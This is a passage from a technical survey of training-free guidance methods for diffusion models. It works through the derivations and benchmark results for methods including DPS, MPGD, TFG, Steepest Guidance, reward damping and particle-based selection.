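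The expense does buy something. Ye and colleagues prove that for a perfectly trained prior, in this notation,

$$J_t = \frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t^2}\, \Sigma_t,$$

where $\Sigma_t$ is the covariance of the finished sample given $x_t$. Suppose the objective asks for one pixel of a wing to be bluer. If the plausible endings all give neighbouring wing pixels the same colour, multiplying by $\Sigma_t$ makes the whole wing bluer. If the prior has already settled the colour, the variance is close to zero and the push disappears. So the backward pass translates the scorer's request into changes that the prior considers possible.

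*Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion* (MPGD), by He and colleagues, leaves $J_t$ out. It differentiates the objective with respect to the clean estimate and moves the estimate directly,

$$\hat{x}_0 \leftarrow \hat{x}_0 + c_t\, \nabla r(\hat{x}_0),$$

before completing the usual DDIM step. Only the scorer needs a backward pass. In the wing example, the first push changes a single pixel, and any change to its neighbours has to come from later denoising. The name refers to the aim of keeping samples realistic, which is a separate question from the saving in computation. The original method can also pass the estimate through an autoencoder to clean it up, but Ye and colleagues omit that option because a suitable autoencoder is rarely available without training.

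The saving is smaller for latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, which generate a compressed code and then decode it into pixels. When the scorer takes pixels as input, even MPGD must backpropagate through the decoder.

*When Test-Time Guidance Is Enough* (2026) describes another shortcut, from Moufad and colleagues (2025). The shortcut evaluates the noise prediction at a separate random point with the same distribution as $x_t$, so the prediction is constant during differentiation. This amounts to setting $\partial \varepsilon_\theta / \partial x_t$ to zero, which leaves $J_t \approx I/\alpha_t$. The push then follows the scorer's gradient alone, as in MPGD, and no longer uses the covariance. The 2026 paper tests this kind of guidance for image editing on FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, two large text-to-image models.

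What the prior's network predicts matters for methods that keep $J_t$. A network that predicts noise has to divide by $\alpha_t$ to produce a clean estimate, which magnifies errors in its derivatives about twentyfold when $\alpha_t = 0.05$. A network that predicts the clean sample directly avoids the division. Lee and Lee ran their bird-species test with DPS and two of its descendants, LGD and FreeDoM, at about 100 network evaluations per image. Under all three methods, the model that predicts clean samples produced images closer to photographs of the target species than the models that predict velocity or noise did.

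### Smoothing, re-noising and inner optimisation

Loss-guided diffusion (LGD), by Song and colleagues, tries to restore some of the missing average. It scatters $n$ points around the clean estimate and uses

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\!\big(\lambda\, r(\hat{x}_0 + \tau_t \delta_j)\big), \qquad \delta_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where the width $\tau_t$ shrinks as the noise does. The prior still runs once per step and only the scorer runs $n$ times. In the Gaussian example with $\tau_t = \sigma_t$, the scattered points follow the true distribution of endings, so with enough of them LGD recovers the exact guidance term. Images don't behave this way. Their possible endings differ in coordinated ways, such as pose or lighting, while LGD adds independent speckle to a blurred picture.

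Ye and colleagues tested whether a better estimate of the average helps. On a labelling task, accuracy was 65.8% with one scattered point, 65.2% with two and 64.9% with four. Extra points did not help, so they argue that LGD's benefit comes from the noise itself, which moves the clean estimate out of bad regions. Even that benefit may be small, because they tuned the smoothing width to 0.001 for seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, which is practically no smoothing. *Finetuning-Free Diffusion Model with Adaptive Constraint Guidance for Inorganic Crystal Structure Generation* drops this part of the method, on the grounds that repeated re-noising already supplies the randomness.

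That re-noising comes from FreeDoM, by Yu and colleagues, which extends DPS from inverse problems to any differentiable measure of distance from a goal. FreeDoM's main addition is *time travel*. After a guided step from $t$ to $t-1$, it adds fresh noise to return to level $t$,

$$x_t = \frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_{t-1}}\, x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\sigma_t^2 - \frac{\alpha_t^2}{\alpha_{t-1}^2}\,\sigma_{t-1}^2}\;\, z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

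and then repeats the guided step. Each round lets the prior repair damage from the last push while the objective pushes again. Each extra round adds to the cost, and more rounds are not always better. Ye and colleagues explain that repetition washes out errors left over from noisier levels but accumulates errors in the current guidance. In their tests, sample quality improved with the first few rounds and had worsened by about ten.

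Universal Guidance, by Bansal and colleagues, combines time travel with two forms of guidance. The first applies the DPS gradient to the predicted noise. The second solves a small optimisation problem within each sampling step, looking for a change $\Delta$ to the clean estimate that maximises $r(\hat{x}_0 + \Delta)$. The method approximates $\Delta$ with $m$ gradient steps, then subtracts $(\alpha_t/\sigma_t)\Delta$ from the predicted noise so that the new estimate and the new noise still combine to give $x_t$. These gradient steps involve only the scorer, so they take little compute when the scorer is much smaller than the prior. However, the inner problem doesn't constrain $\hat{x}_0 + \Delta$ to be plausible, and a long search with an image classifier as the scorer is essentially an old method for making fooling images.

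### Five settings that cover the family

Ye and colleagues noticed that these methods fit into one algorithm, which they named Training-Free Guidance, or TFG. It has five settings: the number of time-travel rounds $N_{\text{recur}}$, the number of inner steps $N_{\text{iter}}$, the smoothing width $\bar\gamma$, and two schedules of strengths, $\rho_t$ and $\mu_t$. Together the two schedules play the part of $\lambda$. At each noise level the algorithm first defines a smoothed objective,

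$$\tilde{r}_t(x) = \log \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\exp r(x + \bar\gamma \sigma_t \delta)\big],$$

and then repeats the following $N_{\text{recur}}$ times:

1. Compute the clean estimate $\hat{x}_0$ from $x_t$.
2. Differentiate through the prior: $\Delta_t = \rho_t \nabla_{x_t}\, \tilde{r}_t(\hat{x}_0(x_t))$.
3. Starting from $\Delta_0 = 0$, improve the clean estimate $N_{\text{iter}}$ times: $\Delta_0 \leftarrow \Delta_0 + \mu_t \nabla \tilde{r}_t(\hat{x}_0 + \Delta_0)$.
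4. Take the ordinary sampling step and add $\frac{\alpha_{t-1}}{\alpha_t}\Delta_t + \alpha_{t-1}\Delta_0$.
5. If another round is due, add noise to return to level $t$.

Fixing some of the settings recovers the earlier methods:

| Method | $N_{\text{recur}}$ | $N_{\text{iter}}$ | $\bar\gamma$ | $\rho_t$ (through the prior) | $\mu_t$ (clean estimate only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPS | 1 | 0 | 0 | free | 0 |
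| LGD | 1 | 0 | free | free | 0 |
| FreeDoM | free | 0 | 0 | free | 0 |
| MPGD | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | free |
| Universal Guidance | free | free | 0 | free | free |
| TFG | free | free | free | free | free |

Since TFG includes the other methods as special cases, its best settings can't do worse than theirs, but those settings can be hard to find. Ye and colleagues fixed the shape of each schedule and ran their doubling search over each schedule's overall size and the smoothing width, for at most six rounds. On CIFAR-10 this gave 51.95% accuracy, almost as good as the 52.30% from an exhaustive grid. But on one molecular property, the energy of the highest occupied orbital, MPGD beat TFG because the search stopped before TFG's strength had grown large enough.

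For the schedules, they compared three shapes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Strengths that rise as the noise falls did best, constant strengths came next, and falling strengths did worst, whatever the other settings were. Ding and colleagues go further and guide only the last few steps. In their application the prior generates robot actions, the objective is a learned critic that predicts long-run reward, and the critic is unreliable on the crude estimates available earlier. They also control the size of the push. After mixing the reward direction with random noise, they rescale the result to the length that Gaussian noise would typically have in that many dimensions. (Their guided actions then become training targets for the robot's policy, so the full method is not zero-shot, although the guided step is.)

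The right timing seems to depend on the objective. With Stable Diffusion, Takakura and colleagues guided the first 50 of 160 steps when rewarding blue or easily compressed images, because these properties depend on global structure that forms early. For two learned predictors of human preference, they guided the last 40 steps. This fits with Lee and Lee's view that guidance has to act early, if the goal concerns the overall structure of the image.

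### The 2024 benchmark

Before TFG, most papers in this family tested their methods on different tasks and compared them mainly by eye. Ye and colleagues ran all six methods on 7 pretrained models, 16 tasks and 40 targets, which took more than 2,000 hours on A100 processors. The tasks included deblurring images, restoring damaged audio, and guiding samples toward class labels, facial attributes, artistic styles and molecular properties. On average, TFG improved on the best earlier method for each task by 8.5%.

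This is an average of relative changes, which range from −2.5% to 22.5%. For generating particular bird species, an 18.7% gain means accuracy rose from 1.07% to 1.27%. The earlier methods had no consistent ranking. MPGD was the best of them on six tasks, FreeDoM on five, DPS on three and Universal Guidance on two.

The label tasks show most clearly how far these methods fell short. The table below gives accuracy, measured by a separate classifier, and Fréchet inception distance (FID) from real images of the requested class. A lower FID is better.

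| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 FID | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPS | 50.1% | 172 | 38.8% | 193 |
| LGD | 32.2% | 102 | 11.5% | 210 |
| FreeDoM | 34.8% | 135 | 19.7% | 200 |
| MPGD | 38.0% | 88.3 | 6.8% | 239 |
| Universal Guidance | 45.9% | 94.2 | 25.5% | 205 |
| TFG | 52.0% | 91.7 | 40.9% | 176 |
| TFG, four time-travel rounds | 77.1% | 73.9 | 59.8% | 165 |

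None of these results matches the 85% accuracy that a noise-trained classifier reached on CIFAR-10. DPS had the highest accuracy of the earlier methods there but by far the worst FID, which means the classifier assigned many of its images to the target class even though they did not resemble the dataset. MPGD had lower accuracy but a better FID than DPS on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, which has larger images and harder classes, MPGD did worse on both measures, which suggests that the covariance it leaves out can matter a good deal.

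The averages combine very different results for different classes. With one round, TFG produced the requested class 83% of the time for ships and 80% for aeroplanes, but only 30% for deer and 28% for birds. The best settings also varied from class to class, even though the prior and the classifier stayed the same. A published guidance strength is therefore at best a starting point for a new objective.

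The table provides only limited evidence about the methods themselves. Every result except those in the last row uses a single round, which turns off time travel. According to the settings above, FreeDoM is then the same algorithm as DPS, yet their CIFAR-10 accuracies differ by 15 points. The difference must come from tuned strengths, schedules or other implementation details, which can matter as much as the choice of method. For instance, FreeDoM's public code contains strength schedules that its paper doesn't mention.

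Ye and colleagues also tested why training-free guidance lags behind. They took the classifier trained on noisy images, fixed its noise-level input at zero, and used it as an ordinary clean-image classifier. The same guidance algorithms then produced far less messy images, so much of the shortfall comes from ordinary scorers not being trained on noisy images. Tests that use a noise-trained classifier, including some in the original LGD work, therefore make training-free guidance look better than it would with a downloaded scorer.

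Other results were encouraging. Men with blond hair make up about 1% of the face dataset used to train one of the priors. When two downloaded classifiers guided that prior toward this combination, 46.7% of the generated faces had both attributes.

### Later comparisons

*Temporal Alignment Guidance* (2025) reran the label tasks with TFG as the baseline and added a correction meant to keep partly denoised samples within the region the prior was trained on. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, the correction raised accuracy from 55.8% to 61.5% and lowered FID from 114.1 to 102.7. In another, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 84.4% and FID fell from 77.5 to 47.1.

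The larger gain would nearly match guidance with a noise-trained classifier. But the gain was 6 points in one comparison and 30 in the other, so the typical benefit is uncertain. The FID values are also hard to compare with those from 2024, because FID depends on the number of images generated. *Temporal Alignment Guidance* reports better values with 50,000 images. The accuracies of TFG alone are easier to compare. They range from 54% to 56%, close to the original 52%.

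### Steepest Guidance, and what each method aims at

The tilted distribution is the justification for all of these methods, but they follow it to different degrees. DPS, LGD and FreeDoM approximate its guidance term. MPGD and the inner loop of Universal Guidance just use gradient ascent on the reward at the clean estimate, and rely on later denoising to keep the sample plausible. Ye and colleagues define TFG's target as a tilted distribution, but on the label tasks they chose its settings by accuracy alone, which favors strong guidance whether or not the samples follow that distribution.

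In *Steepest Guidance*, published in September 2026, Takakura and colleagues make the choice explicit. They give up on estimating the tilt and try to raise the average reward as fast as possible at every step. If $\kappa$ is the strength of the push, the guidance becomes

$$\kappa s_t^2\, \nabla_{x_t} \mathbb{E}[r(x_0) \mid x_t] \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad s_t^2\, \nabla_{x_t} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda r(x_0)} \mid x_t\big].$$

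Without the logarithm, a finite batch of endings gives an unbiased estimate. The method draws $k$ possible endings $x_0^{(1)}, \dots, x_0^{(k)}$ from the current sample, scores them, and weights the gradient of each one's log-probability by its score. Tweedie's formula turns that gradient into a simple expression, and the estimate becomes

$$\nabla_{x_t} \mathbb{E}[r(x_0) \mid x_t] \approx \frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t^2} \cdot \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big(r(x_0^{(i)}) - b_i\big)\big(x_0^{(i)} - \hat{x}_0\big),$$

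where $b_i$ is the average score of the other endings. The sample moves toward endings that scored better than the rest and away from those that scored worse. The calculation needs neither the gradient of the reward nor a backward pass through the prior, so it works for objectives such as the size of a compressed file. The cost lies in producing $k$ endings at every guided step.

With a linear reward, the expected value of this guidance is $J_t^{\top}\nabla r$, which is the DPS gradient. The two also agree in the Gaussian example, where the reward is quadratic and both equal $2\alpha_t(3 - \alpha_t x_t)$. So a method designed to approximate the tilt can instead follow the gradient of the average reward.

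Takakura and colleagues tested Steepest Guidance on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX with three prompts and four rewards, generating 32 images for each combination. They compared it with DOIT, which estimates the tilt's guidance term from sampled endings, and SVDD, which selects among candidate samples. When FLUX generated a portrait of a golden-yellow lion, the score from ImageReward, a model of human preferences, was 0.05 without guidance, 0.45 with DOIT, 0.92 with SVDD and 1.66 with Steepest Guidance. When the reward favoured small files, Steepest Guidance cut the average JPEG size on Stable Diffusion from about 144 to 53 kilobytes, while SVDD cut it only to 135. Steepest Guidance had the highest average reward in 22 of the 24 combinations, and SVDD was slightly ahead in the other two.

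Strengthening DOIT's guidance didn't close the gap, so guidance strength alone doesn't explain the difference. Rewards also improved as the number of endings $k$ rose from 4 to 32, unlike in the LGD test, where the extra points were noisy copies of one estimate. Drawing true endings takes too much computation, so Takakura and colleagues used a separately pretrained shortcut network for FLUX and one-step denoising for Stable Diffusion, which means the estimate in these experiments is no longer strictly unbiased.

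Average reward is a natural measure for a method that maximises reward, but a poor test of how well a method samples from the tilted distribution, which trades some reward for closeness to the prior. The experiments also didn't include DPS or TFG, so they don't show whether Steepest Guidance improves on the methods in the 2024 benchmark.

For users who do want the tilt, Takakura and colleagues offer a regularised version of Steepest Guidance. It adds $(\kappa/\lambda)s_t^2$ times the prior's score, which draws samples back toward likely regions, and multiplies the sampler's random noise by $\sqrt{1 + 2\kappa/\lambda}$, which keeps them from collapsing onto a few high-reward points. They prove that, under smoothness and regularity conditions, the output distribution approaches the tilted distribution with strength $\lambda$ as $\kappa$ grows. In a test with two equal modes and a reward of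 10 for positive samples, plain Steepest Guidance chose the right mode but produced the wrong distribution within it, while the regularised version came close to the exact tilt. On images, the regularised version achieved a better trade-off between blueness and ImageReward. ImageReward served as a rough stand-in for closeness to the prior because the KL divergence could not be measured directly.

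## Why the one-point estimate overshoots and misses modes

Plug-in guidance scores one estimated final sample instead of averaging over all the possible ones. In June 2026, Dandapanthula and Boffi showed that this shortcut is enough to make guidance fail, even with a perfect prior and a simple quadratic reward. Their setting has no learned scorer, so the failure can't come from flaws in one, which people often blame when strong guidance fails.

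### How much too strong the push is

Suppose the possible endings of $x_t$ are Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $v$, and the reward is $r(x) = -(x-a)^2$. Exact guidance needs the average of $e^{-\lambda(x-a)^2}$ over those endings. As a function of $x$, this exponential is a Gaussian curve centred on $a$ with variance $1/(2\lambda)$. Averaging one Gaussian curve over another adds their variances, so

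$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda r(x_0)} \,\big|\, x_t\big] = -\frac{(m-a)^2}{2\left(v + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\right)} + \text{const} = -\frac{\lambda (m-a)^2}{1+2\lambda v} + \text{const}.$$

The plug-in version scores only the mean, which gives $-\lambda(m-a)^2$. With a Gaussian prior, $v$ is the same for every $x_t$, so the plug-in gradient points in the right direction but is too large by a factor of $1+2\lambda v$.

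The plug-in push is proportional to $a - m$, the distance from the average ending to the target. The exact push is proportional to $(a-m)/(1+2\lambda v)$, the distance to the target from an average that weights each ending by $e^{\lambda r}$. Endings that would land near $a$ without guidance get the most weight, so this average is closer to the target and the exact push is smaller.

The guided step in the previous section had $\alpha_t = 0.6$, so the endings had variance 0.64 and the factor was 2.28. Guidance moved the sample by 1.08 when it should have moved it by 0.47. The factor is 3 at pure noise and falls to 1 as the noise disappears.

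Dandapanthula and Boffi analyse a slightly different method, which draws a random ending at each step and differentiates the reward there. For a Gaussian prior and a quadratic reward, the average push from a random ending equals the push from the clean estimate. They also prove that the randomness averages out as the steps get smaller, so their result applies to DPS-style guidance in this example.

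### The Gaussian example, completed

In the running example, with its reward of $-(x-3)^2$, noise and data have the same distribution, so with small steps the unguided deterministic sampler leaves each sample where it started. All the movement comes from guidance. As $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, the sample follows

$$\frac{dx}{d\alpha} = \frac{2\lambda(3 - \alpha x)}{1 + 2\lambda(1-\alpha^2)} \;\;\text{(exact)}, \qquad \frac{dx}{d\alpha} = 2\lambda(3 - \alpha x) \;\;\text{(plug-in)}.$$

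With $\lambda = 1$, the exact equation gives the tilted distribution, $\mathcal{N}(2, 0.333)$. The plug-in equation gives a Gaussian with mean

$$3 \cdot 2e^{-1}\int_0^1 e^{u^2}\,du \approx 3.23$$

and variance $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$.

The plug-in mean lies beyond the reward's peak at 3, so moving it back toward 3 would increase both the reward and the probability under the prior. The sample overshoots because the gradient depends on the clean estimate, $\alpha x$, which is smaller than $x$. When $\alpha$ reaches about 0.67, the average sample is already at 3, but its clean estimate is only 2, so guidance continues to increase $x$.

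The exact tilted distribution maximises average reward minus divergence from the prior. This objective is −3.55 for the exact distribution and −5.97 for plug-in guidance. Plug-in guidance has a higher average reward (−0.19 compared with −1.33), but it also diverges more from the prior (5.78 compared with 2.22).

The gap widens with guidance strength:

| $\lambda$ | Exact mean | Exact variance | Plug-in mean | Plug-in variance |
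|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.17 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 3.23 | 0.135 |
| 10 | 2.86 | 0.048 | 3.18 | 0.000000002 |

The plug-in variance, $e^{-2\lambda}$, shrinks exponentially as $\lambda$ rises. The two methods nearly agree when guidance is weak, but at $\lambda = 10$ the plug-in samples are practically identical to one another, while the exact target still has a standard deviation of 0.22.

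Turning down the guidance strength doesn't solve the problem. Plug-in guidance with $\lambda = 0.44$ has the correct mean of 2, but its variance is 0.41. With $\lambda = 0.55$ the variance is correct, but the mean is 2.32.

The size and even the direction of the error depend on how the method predicts the finished sample. If the sampler adds less randomness and the starting noise accounts for half of the variance in the finished sample, Dandapanthula and Boffi's formulas give $\mathcal{N}(1.36, 0.37)$ for plug-in guidance, which falls short of the target. Flow map reward guidance, the method in *How to Guide Your Flow*, follows the unguided deterministic path to its end and differentiates the reward there. It never overshoots the peak, but in this example it gives a mean of 2.87 and a variance of only 0.002, so it loses almost all the variety.

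### Missed modes

Overshooting happens within one region of the prior. When the prior has several modes, guidance should also change how often samples end up in each mode.

For the earlier example with two equal modes and a penalty of $R$ for negative samples, Dandapanthula and Boffi prove the following probabilities of ending on the positive side:

| Method | Probability of the better mode |
|---|---|
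| Exact guidance | $1/(1+e^{-\lambda R})$ |
| Plug-in guidance, any finite number of endings | $1/2$ |
| Best-of-$n$ over plug-in samples | $1 - 2^{-n}$ |

Plug-in guidance does nothing here because the reward is flat everywhere except at the jump, and a random ending almost never lands exactly there. Best-of-$n$ compares the rewards of finished samples instead of using gradients, so it fails only when all $n$ samples are negative.

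Smooth rewards cause a milder form of the problem seen with a reward that has no gradient. Once the noise is fairly light, nearly all the endings of $x_t$ lie in the mode it is already approaching. Plug-in guidance uses the reward's slope at those endings, so a much higher reward in a distant mode barely affects it. In the exact value function, that mode's weight grows exponentially with its reward, so even a small chance of reaching it can produce a strong pull. When Dandapanthula and Boffi replaced the step with a smooth bump centred at 3, plug-in guidance did send more samples to the positive side.

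Potaptchik, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment*, found the same problem when generating handwritten digits. They used a classifier to define a target with chosen proportions of several digits. DPS produced far too many of the most common digit, while guidance based on sampled endings approached the target proportions as the number of endings grew.

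Best-of-$n$ finds good modes, but it doesn't sample them at the frequencies of the tilted distribution. With $\lambda R = 3$, exact guidance chooses the better mode 95% of the time and best-of-5 chooses it 97% of the time. With $\lambda R = 1$, exact guidance chooses it only 73% of the time, but best-of-5 still chooses it 97% of the time. The theorem also assumes that half of the unguided samples are good. If only one unguided sample in a thousand comes from the good mode, best-of-16 finds that mode 1.6% of the time. One way to use that computation better is to compare partial samples during generation, as particle methods do.

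### Sampling more endings

One remedy is to draw $k$ endings at each step, weight them by $e^{\lambda r}$ and use their combined gradient. This approaches exact guidance as $k$ grows, but the improvement can be slow. In the Gaussian example, the push depends on the distance from the target to the weighted average of the sampled endings. That average can't lie beyond the most extreme ending in the batch, and the largest of $k$ Gaussian draws is, on average, at most $\sqrt{2\log k}$ standard deviations above the mean.

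Dandapanthula and Boffi use this fact to prove that the final distributions with $k$ endings and with one ending differ by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log k}$. They measure the difference by the farthest any sample has to move when the two distributions are matched as closely as possible. The bound for 4,096 endings is only twice the bound for 8. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the improvement, so it can't be used to work out how many endings a particular problem needs. The limit matters most for samples far from the target, because the plug-in error grows in proportion to that distance.

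Potaptchik and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, the part of the error that comes from using $N$ endings shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. However, their constant grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the guarantee is of little use for images with a realistic number of endings. Their clearest experimental success was on a two-dimensional inverse problem with a known answer. Two or four endings per step were enough to beat DPS. With 128 endings, the distance from the correct distribution was 0.29 or 0.51, depending on the estimator, compared with 2.49 without guidance.

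The estimator with the lower error in that test moves $x_t$ toward the weighted average of its sampled endings, without differentiating the reward. In the two-mode example, it would get a useful signal from any batch with both positive and negative endings. The 50% result therefore applies to methods that rely on the reward's gradient, not to every method that uses finitely many endings. On the digits, though, the gradient-based estimator did much better.

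These methods need clean samples that the prior could produce from $x_t$. LGD avoids generating them by adding Gaussian noise to the clean estimate, but Shen and colleagues argue that this fails for images because they are high-dimensional. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values. If each receives independent noise of standard deviation $\tau$, almost every noisy copy lies about $443\tau$ from the centre, because the individual variations average out. The copies therefore lie on a thin shell and are very unlikely to include plausible finished images.

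The Gaussian approximation gives every region some probability, but it gives the true endings so little that no feasible number of draws would find them. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that extra noisy copies didn't improve accuracy.

### Faster ways to look ahead

Holderrieth, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *GLASS Flows*, found a faster way to draw true endings that uses only the frozen prior.

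They start a second sampling process from fresh noise and keep $x_t$ fixed as a condition. Let $z_s$ be the partly denoised sample in this inner process, at noise level $s$. Both $x_t$ and $z_s$ are noisy measurements of the same unknown $x_0$, so one can combine them into a weighted average that gives more weight to the cleaner measurement:

$$S = \frac{\dfrac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t^2}\,x_t + \dfrac{\alpha_s}{\sigma_s^2}\,z_s}{\dfrac{\alpha_t^2}{\sigma_t^2} + \dfrac{\alpha_s^2}{\sigma_s^2}}.$$

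This average equals $x_0$ plus Gaussian noise whose variance is one over the denominator. After rescaling, it looks like a noisy sample at some lower noise level, which the pretrained model can denoise. The inner process uses the resulting clean estimate to reach a random ending of $x_t$, which varies with the starting noise.

On ImageNet, this method produced more realistic endings than standard random sampling with the same number of steps, and its value function estimates were closer to a compute-intensive reference. But each ending still requires several runs of the prior, and a gradient-based method also has to backpropagate through them.

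Meta Flow Maps reduce the inner process to one network evaluation. The network takes $x_t$, its noise level and fresh noise, and returns an ending. It can learn from data or from a pretrained flow model. Training doesn't involve the guidance objective, so the same network can be used with any objective chosen later. The method is therefore zero-shot with respect to the objective, but each prior needs its own trained map.

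Potaptchik and colleagues turned an existing ImageNet generator into such a map. With four sampling steps, its FID was 1.97, compared with 1.51 for the deterministic model they started from, so adding the ability to sample varied endings slightly reduced image quality. With guidance, a single sample outscored the best of 1,000 unguided samples on several rewards. This is strong evidence that the method finds high rewards with little compute, but these results don't show whether the samples follow the tilted distribution.

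*Diamond Maps* (Holderrieth, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a similar trained map and a second version that needs no further training if a suitable flow map already exists. A standard flow map gives only one ending for each $x_t$, because it jumps to the end of a deterministic path. The second version makes several noisy copies of $x_t$, maps each to a finished image, and reweights the results because they don't follow the true distribution of endings.

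With the correct weights, this estimate approaches exact guidance as the number of copies grows. But at high resolution, parts of the weights became so large that the reward had little influence. The experiments therefore used simplified weights based on the reward alone, for which this convergence isn't guaranteed.

Those experiments used GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether images contain the objects, counts, colours and positions in the prompt. A FLUX flow map scored 0.57 without guidance. Diamond Maps, with 64 endings at each of ten guided steps, raised the score to 0.785 in 483 seconds. Best-of-64 reached 0.748 in 703 seconds, and guidance with a single deterministic ending reached 0.737 in 46 seconds. The single ending therefore achieved most of the improvement in about a tenth of the time Diamond Maps needed, though the score kept rising as the number of endings grew. On another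 model, SANA-Sprint, extra endings helped less, and the best setting used only four.

### Reward damping

Dandapanthula and Boffi propose a cheaper correction for the overshoot. Since the plug-in push is too large by a known factor, they divide by it, replacing the constant strength $\lambda$ with

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda}{1 + 2\lambda v_t}, \qquad v_t = \frac{\sigma^2 \sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \alpha_t^2 \sigma^2},$$

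where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the prior. This *reward damping* weakens guidance while the ending is uncertain and restores the full strength at the end. In the running example, $v_t = \sigma_t^2$ and the result is exactly $\mathcal{N}(2, 0.333)$. The correction takes no extra computation. It also offers an explanation for Ye and colleagues' finding that guidance strengths worked best when they rose as the noise fell.

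The formula is exact only for this quadratic reward and a Gaussian prior with equal variance in every direction. Real priors have no single variance, so users have to tune $\sigma$. The 2 in the denominator comes from the curvature of $-(x-a)^2$, and other rewards curve differently. With a linear reward and Gaussian endings, for example, plug-in guidance is already exact, and damping makes it too weak. Damping doesn't help with missed modes either, because rescaling a zero gradient leaves it at zero. It also can't correct flow map reward guidance, whose error isn't just one of scale.

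Dandapanthula and Boffi also tried damping on two-dimensional mixtures with tilted shapes, unequal weights and off-centre modes. In their plots of 200 samples, damping restored spread that plug-in guidance had lost. When the reward had two peaks, damping only partly corrected the problem.

### The checkerboard and FLUX.1 tests

To test a case with many modes, Dandapanthula and Boffi trained a small model on points spread evenly over the 18 filled squares of a checkerboard. The reward was a smooth bump near the centre, and they drew 5,000 samples per method with $\lambda = 10$. The exact tilt had a total variance of 0.46, while plug-in guidance gave 1.93 with one ending and 1.40 with eight. Here the plug-in samples were too spread out because many stayed in squares far from the reward. Combining damping with best-of-$n$ brought the samples much closer to the exact tilt.

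Their image experiments used FLUX.1, with 12 billion parameters, and Diamond Maps to predict the endings. They compared ordinary plug-in guidance with damping on three rewards:

- **Blueness.** Plug-in guidance washed the orange out of a fox's fur, while damping kept the fur orange and turned its sweater and the background blue.
- **Masked brightness.** The reward favoured brightness inside a circle at the top right and darkness elsewhere. Plug-in guidance removed a welder from the picture to brighten the circle, and damping kept the welder.
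- **ImageReward.** For a prompt that asked for a miner above and below ground in a split scene, plug-in guidance ignored the split and damping preserved it.

This evidence is only qualitative. It consists of selected prompts with four images per setting, and the comparison rests on how the pictures look.

The experiments also test the damping formula only indirectly. Dandapanthula and Boffi rescaled every gradient to length 1 before applying the guidance strength, which removes the error in size that the formula is meant to correct. Their usual damped setting was $\lambda = 100$ with $\sigma = 0.1$. The formula then gives a strength between 33 and 37 for the first 80% of the sampling time, so damping acts mostly like a weaker constant strength. The undamped comparisons used strengths of 50 or 100, plus a lower setting of 50 for four of the six prompts and 30 for the other two. Some of the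 visible improvement may therefore come from weaker guidance rather than the shape of the schedule.

One FLUX.1 experiment does report scores. The prompt asked for a diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE DINER", and the reward came from a vision-language model's answer to whether the word "ECLIPSE" was clearly readable. The table gives the average probability of "yes", based on 20 images per method:

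| Method | One image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Plug-in, one ending | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Plug-in, eight endings | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Damped, one ending | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Plug-in guidance with one ending lowered the score it was supposed to raise. Damping removed that loss, but its improvement over no guidance was within the margin of error. With best-of-16 selection, all four methods scored nearly the same, so choosing among finished images helped far more than guidance did. The best-of-16 figures all reuse the same 20 images, so small differences between them are especially unreliable.

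## Guidance by selecting among many partial samples

Selection, which did very well in the neon-sign test, requires only a score for each sample, so the objective can be a file size, a physics simulation or a classifier that runs on someone else's server. However, it needs far more compute as good samples become rarer. Particle methods try to reduce this compute by selecting among samples before they are finished.

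### Best-of-n and importance sampling

Best-of-n draws $n$ finished samples from the prior and keeps the one with the highest reward. It has no guidance-strength parameter, and its output moves further from the prior as $n$ grows. *Importance sampling* starts from the same batch but picks a sample at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$. With a large enough batch, the chosen sample follows the tilted distribution.

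Both methods can only choose from what the prior produces. *Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models* (Wu, Trippe and colleagues, 2023) points out that importance sampling needs a number of samples exponential in the KL divergence of the target from the prior. In the running Gaussian example with $\lambda = 1$, the divergence is 2.22, so the number needed is on the order of $e^{2.22}$, or about 9. If a sample had ten independent coordinates, each with that same prior and reward, the divergences would add up to about 22, and the number needed would be around 4 billion.

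Much of this computation goes into samples that were failing early on. If the prompt asks for two cubes and the coarse layout shows only one after 30 of 100 steps, the other 70 are probably wasted.

### Sequential Monte Carlo with four particles

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) runs $k$ partial samples, or particles, side by side and repeats three operations:

1. Propose: denoise each particle for one or more steps.
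2. Weight: score each particle's clean estimate and turn the score into a weight.
3. Resample: draw $k$ particles from the current $k$, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to the weights.

Resampling tends to drop particles with low weights and copy those with high weights. The copies then separate, because the sampler adds different random noise to each of them. (A deterministic sampler would keep them identical.)

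Suppose that four particles reach their first check with $\lambda = 1$. Each weight is $e$ raised to the particle's score.

| Particle | Score | Weight | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| C | 1 | 2.72 | 0.90 |
| D | 2 | 7.39 | 2.44 |

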